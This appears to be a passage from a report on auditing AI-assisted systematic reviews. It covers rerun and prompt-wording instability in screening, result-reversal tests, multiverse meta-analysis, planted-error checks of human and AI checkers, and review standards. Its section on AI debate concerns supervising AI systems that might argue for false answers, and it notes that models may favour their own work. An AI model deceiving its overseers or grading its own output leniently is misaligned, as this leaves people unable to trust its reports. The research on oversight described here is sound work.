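| Test | Expected result from a sound system | Tried on AI reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the task again | The same decisions | Yes |
| Reword the question but keep its meaning | The same decisions | Only informally or in part |
| Hide the results | The same decisions | Apparently not |
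| Reverse the finding | The same decisions | Apparently not, though a related test exists for peer review |
| Apply the discard rules to the kept studies | No kept study breaks them | In part |

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) report the most detailed rerun in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. A scoping review maps the research on a broad topic, in this case how people interpret one another's gaze. In March 2026, the team had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 titles and abstracts twice, with the same prompt and the same batches of about 100 records.

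The two runs kept almost the same share of the 316 records known to be eligible, 82.6% in the first and 82.9% in the second. But they disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3% of all records. Among the eligible records, 14 were kept only in the first run and 15 only in the second. A published recall figure would not show that a repeat run would have produced a different set of studies.

The lead reviewer and a team of four student assistants agreed on 72.8% of the records, while the two GPT-5.4 runs agreed on 91.7%. Of the eligible records, 98 passed only one of the two human screenings. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because different reviewers did each human screening, while the same model did both runs. The reviewers' differences also helped them keep more eligible records. Together, the two human screenings kept 310, while the two GPT-5.4 runs kept 276. Both model runs missed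 the same 40 eligible records, and rerunning a model doesn't reveal errors it makes every time.

The way the team supplied the records affected the results more than chance variation between runs did. When GPT-5.4 received all 1,131 records at once, it kept only 66.8% of the eligible ones. But the team did not vary the set-up systematically enough to prove that batch size was the cause.

The study is also limited because one person judged eligibility from the full texts, and nobody read the full texts of 209 records that the first four screenings had all rejected. The models gave a main reason for each exclusion, but Figalová and colleagues did not analyse them. The outputs are public, so someone could check how often the two runs rejected the same record for different reasons.

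Searches can be unstable too. For *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Leon and Kudelka (2026) ran sixteen searches using four AI tools and two search methods, apparently running each combination twice. In one method, the tool answered a request in ordinary language. In the other, it wrote a Boolean query, which combines keywords with AND and OR, for the database Scopus. The researchers examined up to 20 references per run, checked each DOI and compared the results with a librarian's search. After eligibility and quality checks, 37 studies remained.

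Requests in ordinary language often produced too few references, faulty references and results that overlapped little with the librarian's. Boolean queries produced more references that the researchers could verify, but repeated runs still gave different sets. Checking each citation would not reveal this difference, because every reference in each set could be real.

### Rewording the question

The wording of a question can change an AI tool's answer. *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes an informal test in 2025 of Consensus, an AI tool that searches research papers. The tool gave a favourable answer when asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction to the skin. When asked about the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it used different papers and reported that there was too little good evidence.

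Those two questions differ in meaning, so some change is reasonable. A stricter test would use several neutral versions of one question and compare both the answers and the lists of studies. It would also rerun each version unchanged, since Consensus gave different answers to identical questions. The writer asked three times about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy, and only one answer mentioned that the mother's illness might explain the apparent risk.

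Zabaleta and Lin compared three screening prompts, one of which required the model to reason explicitly about exclusion. Such comparisons usually aim to find the wording with the best average score. An auditor would also want to know which records were included under one prompt but excluded under another. Loaded wording is a further risk, since *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites evidence that a non-neutral prompt can bias the quality scores a model gives to papers.

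### Hiding or reversing the results

Eligibility should not normally depend on what a study found. An auditor could remove the results and conclusions from the papers, screen them again and compare the new decisions with the original ones. The titles may need editing too, because they often state the finding. Some criteria require results, such as a rule that the paper must report usable numbers, and the auditor should leave those criteria out of the test. Abstracts sometimes mention which outcome the study measured only in the results, so the edited version has to keep the outcome's name.

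A reversal test is more direct. The auditor changes "reduced infections" to "did not reduce infections" throughout the paper and leaves the methods alone. If the system keeps the favourable version and discards the other, the finding affected the decision, whatever the stated reason. Well-known trials are poor choices for this test because the model may have been trained on the real result.

A single changed decision could be chance, so the auditor needs many pairs. Suppose 200 abstracts each have a favourable and an unfavourable version, and for 25 of them the system keeps one version and discards the other. If the finding had no effect, the 25 versions kept should split about evenly between favourable and unfavourable. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. By comparison, the 94 disagreements between the two GPT-5.4 runs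 split 39 to 55, which could easily occur by chance.

A related experiment changed the style of papers while keeping their findings fixed. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that AI peer reviewers strongly preferred versions rewritten in more confident language, and that the rewriting often changed whether they accepted or rejected a paper. Style can affect a judgment of quality more than a check of eligibility, so the effect on screening may be smaller.

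### Kept studies that break the rule

If a system applies a rule for discarding studies selectively, some of the studies it kept will break that rule. For example, if it discarded trials for not naming their outcome in advance, an auditor can check whether every kept trial did so. This is much less work than rereading the discarded trials, because most reviews keep few studies. If some kept trials break the rule, the auditor should compare their results with those of the trials discarded under it. Similar results in the two groups suggest carelessness. If the kept trials favour the synthesis's conclusion more often than the discarded ones do, that suggests bias.

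Mäntylä and colleagues found some violations of this kind by comparing models with people. One model kept a paper on hardware testing although the criteria explicitly excluded it. In another review, models kept papers from a doctoral symposium, which the criteria also excluded. The researchers did not check whether such mistakes favoured particular findings.

### Restoring discarded studies

Even a wrong exclusion may not affect the conclusion. To find out, an auditor can put the study back and pool the results again. If the weights of the other studies stay the same, the new estimate is:

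new estimate = M + w / (W + w) × (y − M)

Restoring a discarded study changes the pooled estimate most when the study is large and its result is far from the old estimate. In a random-effects model, restoring a study also changes τ², the estimated variance between studies, so the auditor has to repeat the full calculation.

Restoring discarded studies one at a time can miss the effect of a misapplied rule. Suppose the pooled effect is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, and a system wrongly discarded ten small studies, each with an effect of −0.10 and a standard error of 0.20.

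| Studies restored | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| All ten | 0.085 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

No single discarded study seems important, but together they more than halve the effect, so it makes sense to restore all the studies discarded under one criterion at once. The auditor needs usable results from each restored study and should therefore start with the disputed exclusions. In the vitamin D review, those would be the records that failed the outcome rule.

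Twenty discarded studies can form more than a million combinations, so an auditor may have to try a random sample of them. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* did this with the studies it had included, pooling 100,000 random subsets. Two outlying studies caused much of the variation between results.

### Results under every defensible rule

A multiverse meta-analysis extends sensitivity analysis to every combination of defensible choices and reports the full range of results. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* divides these choices into "which" factors, such as the patients and treatments to include, and "how" factors, such as the statistical method.

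In *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices*, Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues (2019) tested how these choices affected a comparison of two drugs for alcohol problems, nalmefene and naltrexone. An analysis funded by nalmefene's manufacturer had favoured nalmefene, while the team's earlier analysis had found no significant difference. No trial had compared the drugs directly, so both analyses relied on trials of each drug against a placebo.

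The team found 60 trials and listed twelve choices, such as whether to include unpublished trials, trials shorter than 12 weeks or trials that enrolled only men or only women. Ten choices had two options and the other two had three, which gives 2¹⁰ × 3², or 9,216 meta-analyses.

| Result | Meta-analyses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nalmefene significantly better | 425 | 4.6% |
| Nalmefene better, not significant | 5,536 | 60.1% |
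| Naltrexone better, not significant | 2,639 | 28.6% |
| Naltrexone significantly better | 616 | 6.7% |

The middle 98% of the estimates ran from −0.29, favouring nalmefene, to 0.29, favouring naltrexone. Someone could therefore have chosen rules that made either drug look better. But the median was −0.04 and 89% of the analyses found no significant difference, so the fairest summary is that the trials do not show which drug is better.

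The shares in the table are not probabilities, because many of the 9,216 analyses used the same trials, and adding another minor choice would change the percentages without any new evidence. Some combinations were hard to defend, such as a fixed-effect model for trials whose results clearly differed. When Palpacuer and colleagues removed such analyses, the range hardly changed.

Deciding which rules are defensible is the hardest part. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a distinction between choices that are equally good, choices that are not equivalent, and choices whose status is uncertain. Only equally good choices clearly belong in the same multiverse. In the persuasion review, for example, comparing AI messages with human persuaders answers a different question from comparing them with neutral text, so mixing the two comparisons would exaggerate the uncertainty. The paper's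 researchers had trouble classifying some of their own choices.

A multiverse can also show that a result is robust. For the link between intelligence and religiosity, 192 combinations of rules left more than one study to pool. Of these, 135 gave a significant negative association and none gave a significant positive one. Changing a few exclusions would be unlikely to reverse that conclusion.

AI agents have begun to run multiverse analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) covers ten published papers, and its charts mark the three analytic choices that most often invalidated each paper's result. It reanalyses individual papers, not literature reviews, but a similar chart for an AI synthesis would show readers which exclusion rules to check first.

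## Studies of human checkers and the rules for AI-assisted reviews

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to read a passage or a record and decide whether the AI got it right. The organisations that set standards for reviews also rely on human checking, since they hold the human authors answerable for whatever the AI produced. Both approaches only work if people notice the errors, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

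Of the 222 evaluations that Harasgama and colleagues mapped, only nine reported how much time or work a tool saved, and only one was a randomised trial. Most measured the tool's technical performance, which shows roughly how often it makes mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes a reviewer would catch or whether the checking uses up the time saved. The search ended in early 2025, so there may be newer trials, but until those are better known, the evidence has to come from related tasks.

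### What expert and non-expert readers notice

In February and March 2025, researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital asked four AI tools to write a review of oculomics, the study of how signs in the eye relate to general health. OpenAI's Deep Research wrote the best one. Experts and non-experts then independently read its unedited review (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*).

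The non-experts struggled to tell the AI's article from an ordinary review. The experts thought it mostly sound, and one expected a mid-tier journal to accept it readily. But the experts found references to papers that do not exist, some credited to real researchers. They also found descriptions of trials that never took place and a false claim that no AI device for oculomics had regulatory approval. The factual errors had looked innocuous to the non-experts.

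The comparison is a little unfair to the non-experts, because they were asked only for an overall impression, while the experts assessed citations and facts. Anyone can look up whether a paper exists, but the non-experts weren't asked to. The false claim about approval is harder to catch, because a reader has to know the field or have some reason to doubt the claim. Ong and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many errors each one missed, so we don't know what share of the errors readers caught. The tool has also changed since the study. Still, a reader's impression that a synthesis is reliable is poor evidence that it is.

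Experts can disagree too. The two who scored the Spanish plume syntheses blind gave the same mark only about a quarter of the time.

### Measuring a checker

A review team can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. Suppose an AI system extracts 1,000 numbers, and a colleague secretly changes 40 that are known to be right. The checker then compares all 1,000 with the papers. If the share of planted errors that the checker catches is c, and the checker also finds f genuine errors, then:

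estimated genuine errors left = f × (1 − c) / c

A checker who catches 30 of the 40 planted errors has a catch rate of 75%. If the same person finds 45 genuine errors, about 15 more probably remain. That estimate is too low if genuine errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when the AI has copied a real number for the wrong group of patients. The team can make the test more realistic by planting errors of that kind. The team can also time the checking and compare it with how long extraction by hand would take.

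Surveys provide little evidence of how carefully researchers check AI output. The figures quoted earlier from Research Solutions and Springer Nature measure how often people use AI tools, not how often they open the sources. UBC Wiki likewise notes only that adoption of traditional AI tools has been modest. Ong and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. This is concerning, but the survey relied on self-reports and was not specifically about reviewers.

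### One AI adviser or two opponents

A non-expert may find it easier to judge a disputed claim after hearing both sides. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. AI researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, hoping that lies would be easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Participants judged whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, then discussed it with GPT-4o for three rounds and judged it again. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o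 argued against each other. In another 448, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

| Participants | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end.

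An adviser that is wrong half the time is unusually bad, though. The published counts imply that people finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for it and 37% of those where it did not. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have been more accurate with it than with the debate. Debate is therefore most useful on questions that a single AI often gets wrong. Disputed literatures may well include many such questions, but a user can't easily tell which they are.

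The choice of participants may also have favoured debate. All 68 participants did the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. But their accuracy before the discussion was only slightly higher, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

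Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. A wrong adviser sharply reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, while debate gave steadier results. These results do not show that debate would help people judge climate claims.

### Whether debate helped people who were wrong

The sceptics gained seven percentage points from debate, as much as everyone else. But they also gained five from the single adviser, and the difference between their final scores with debate and with the adviser was not statistically significant. The sceptics started only two points behind the mainstream group, so they were not especially wrong about the claims in the test.

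The results for people whose first answer was wrong are more informative. Among the very confident, 33% switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% after talking to a single adviser. Among the least confident, the figures were 62% and 54%. Neither difference between debate and the single adviser was significant. Debate had a much clearer advantage in keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among very confident people who started out right, 13% ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 27% after talking to the single adviser.

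The closest thing to a replication is more encouraging but inconclusive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific developments that many people do not know about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each participant judged one debate.

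| Participants | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right about the general topic | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong about the general topic | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall improvement from debate was significant. The gain among people who had been wrong was the largest in the table, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and those people still did worse than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, so comparing the two gains makes debate look better than it should. When people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which was not clearly better than chance. Debate may therefore correct a particular belief without correcting the wider misunderstanding behind it.

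People's confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after they talked to the single adviser, but their accuracy did not improve. Feeling surer after a long conversation with one chatbot may therefore not mean that someone has learned anything.

Both experiments used claims with a known answer, but in a disputed literature each side may be partly right, or the evidence may be too weak to settle the question. Users can borrow the idea by asking for the strongest case against a synthesis in a new session. That seems sensible, but neither team tested it on a literature review.

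### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can read far more than a person can, and it finds many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once, but all the systems together found 93, so a different model is a better second checker than another run of the first.

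The systems still missed many of the same errors. If the eleven systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them missed a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven, all of which were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. This suggests that AI checks of a synthesis could also fail to notice a missing study.

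Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers. The remaining comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, repeat other comments or be wrong, and somebody has to read about 50 comments per paper to find out. Another model scored the comments, and Litvak only spot-checked the results. GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model.

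AI checkers have done much worse at comparing extracted data with the sources. For *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data that people had extracted, then asked a language model to review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed two swapped columns and some swapped rows, which left 40 wrong cells undetected, and it gave page numbers in support of the wrong entries. A current model would probably do better, but the page numbers it gives would still need checking.

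The instructions given to a model also affect its judgments. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals. With a standard prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts had rated as weak. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6%, but reduced the share of sound proposals the model approved from 100% to 74.4%. Knowing how often a model rejects work helps a user judge how much weight to give its approval.

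Using one model both to produce work and to check it adds another problem. The system in *To Err Is Human* (2025) has GPT-5 look for mistakes in published AI papers, then review its own list to remove false alarms. The review can shorten the list, but it can't recover a mistake that the first step missed. A model may also favour its own work. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that found egocentric reasoning among the biases of language models used as evaluators, which is a reason not to let the model that wrote a synthesis grade it.

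Discussion between copies of one model can make their answers worse. Carro and colleagues used prompts to give AI judges true or false beliefs, then had them deliberate in panels. In three-member panels of a single model, lone judges with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while those with a wrong one corrected it only 18% of the time. In seven-member panels of mixed models, judges in the minority gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the variety of models may not be the only cause of the difference.

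### Judging research quality

Some of a reviewer's work requires judgement, such as deciding which of two studies deserves more weight. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a limited comparison. It tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did about as well as chance.

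This does not apply directly to reviews. The proposals described work that nobody had done yet, the "right" answer was what researchers preferred, and each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. One reader objected on the *TASTE* discussion page that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

A finding about the people in TASTE may be more useful to review teams. Agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix. But greater agreement doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, and in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, groups of people were no more accurate after discussing a debate than before (62% compared with 63%).

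### What the position statement and RAISE require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence agreed on common rules for using AI in reviews in November 2025. These four organisations publish or set standards for reviews, and between them cover health, social policy and the environment. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) supports the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a longer set of recommendations.

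| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who is answerable? | The authors, for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and compliance with legal and ethical standards |
| What must they disclose? | Their use of AI, reported transparently in the review |
| Who oversees the AI? | People |
| What must they validate? | Authors have to show that using AI will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review |

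NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, a university library's guide, stresses the last requirement, that authors must demonstrate this and not merely assert it. The statement does not specify how much evidence is enough, and it lists how to justify AI in a particular review as a key area for further guidance.

RAISE gives more detail. Its developers posted a first version in September 2024 and a second in the summer of 2025, which they have since updated twice and submitted to a journal. According to slides from ICASR, an international group that works on automating reviews, RAISE now consists of three documents: recommendations for each role, such as author or tool developer; guidance on building and evaluating tools; and guidance on choosing and using them. Before using a tool, authors should ask whether it has been validated and suits their task. The position statement cites version 2.1,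 which was still in development in September 2025, and directs authors to the latest version.

Authors can't answer these questions alone, because much of the information belongs to the companies that make the tools. Cochrane acknowledges that organisations and authors can't make informed decisions about a tool without this information, and is working with developers such as Covidence on how to provide it.

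### Evidence on compliance

No one seems to have published a count of how many reviews follow the statement, but companies have already announced that they do. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), published a month after the statement, explains how the company's software meets the new standards. It is useful as a list of features, but it is the company's own assessment. Even if the software meets the standards, a review that uses it doesn't if its authors never test the software on their own question.

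Most of the reviews described earlier that let software exclude records automatically did not state when or why people stopped reading. This suggests that authors often leave out what a reader needs to judge the screening, although it doesn't measure compliance with the statement. A direct study of compliance would be fairly simple. Researchers could take reviews registered since November 2025, find those that used AI, and check whether each one describes how the tool was used, gives evidence that it works on that kind of question, and records what people checked.

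### Whether the rules demand too much

People who think the rules are too strict can cite human error rates. In the otto-SR comparison, pairs of human researchers missed 18% of the relevant studies and extracted a fifth of the data incorrectly, yet no rule requires a human team to demonstrate its recall before it starts.

Human reviewers do not always follow their stated methods either. According to the abstract of the review by Harasgama and colleagues, two reviewers screened the citations independently. But the methods section describes one person screening the titles and abstracts and another screening the full texts, which is a weaker check. The discrepancy may be only loose wording, but readers have no way to tell.

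Strict rules also make reviews slower. If people have to repeat everything the AI did, the review takes as long as before, and doctors keep using an out-of-date one in the meantime. Small teams may not be able to afford a validation study for each new model, especially when companies replace models every few months.

There is a good reason to ask more of AI, though, because one popular model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of reviews, while different human teams make different mistakes. In Figalová and colleagues' screening test, two runs of GPT-5.4 had many more missed studies in common than the two human screenings did. Human error rates still support part of the complaint, since a team that screens by hand could also be asked how many studies it misses.

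### Whether they demand too little

Holding authors responsible gives them a reason to check for errors but doesn't help them notice any. An author who reads 50 of 130,000 discarded records and finds nothing relevant has exercised human oversight, even though thousands of relevant studies could be among the rest. The requirement would be more meaningful if authors also had to report how many errors their checks would be expected to catch.

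Disclosure has limits too. The climate review that named the chatbot Grok 3 as lead author disclosed its use of AI as prominently as possible, but readers still could not see how the review had reached its conclusion.

Another limitation is that the rules apply only to authors who publish with the four organisations, although other journals can adopt them. They don't bind companies whose chatbots summarise research for patients, and most people who read an AI synthesis will probably get it from a chatbot of this kind.

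The complaint that the rules demand too little seems stronger, mainly because they require human oversight but no measurement of how well it works. That measurement need not take a large study. Authors could plant a few dozen errors in the extracted data, read a random sample of the discarded records, and publish both results with the sample sizes. Requiring the same of teams that work by hand would also make the rules fairer and let readers compare the likely errors in human and AI-assisted reviews.
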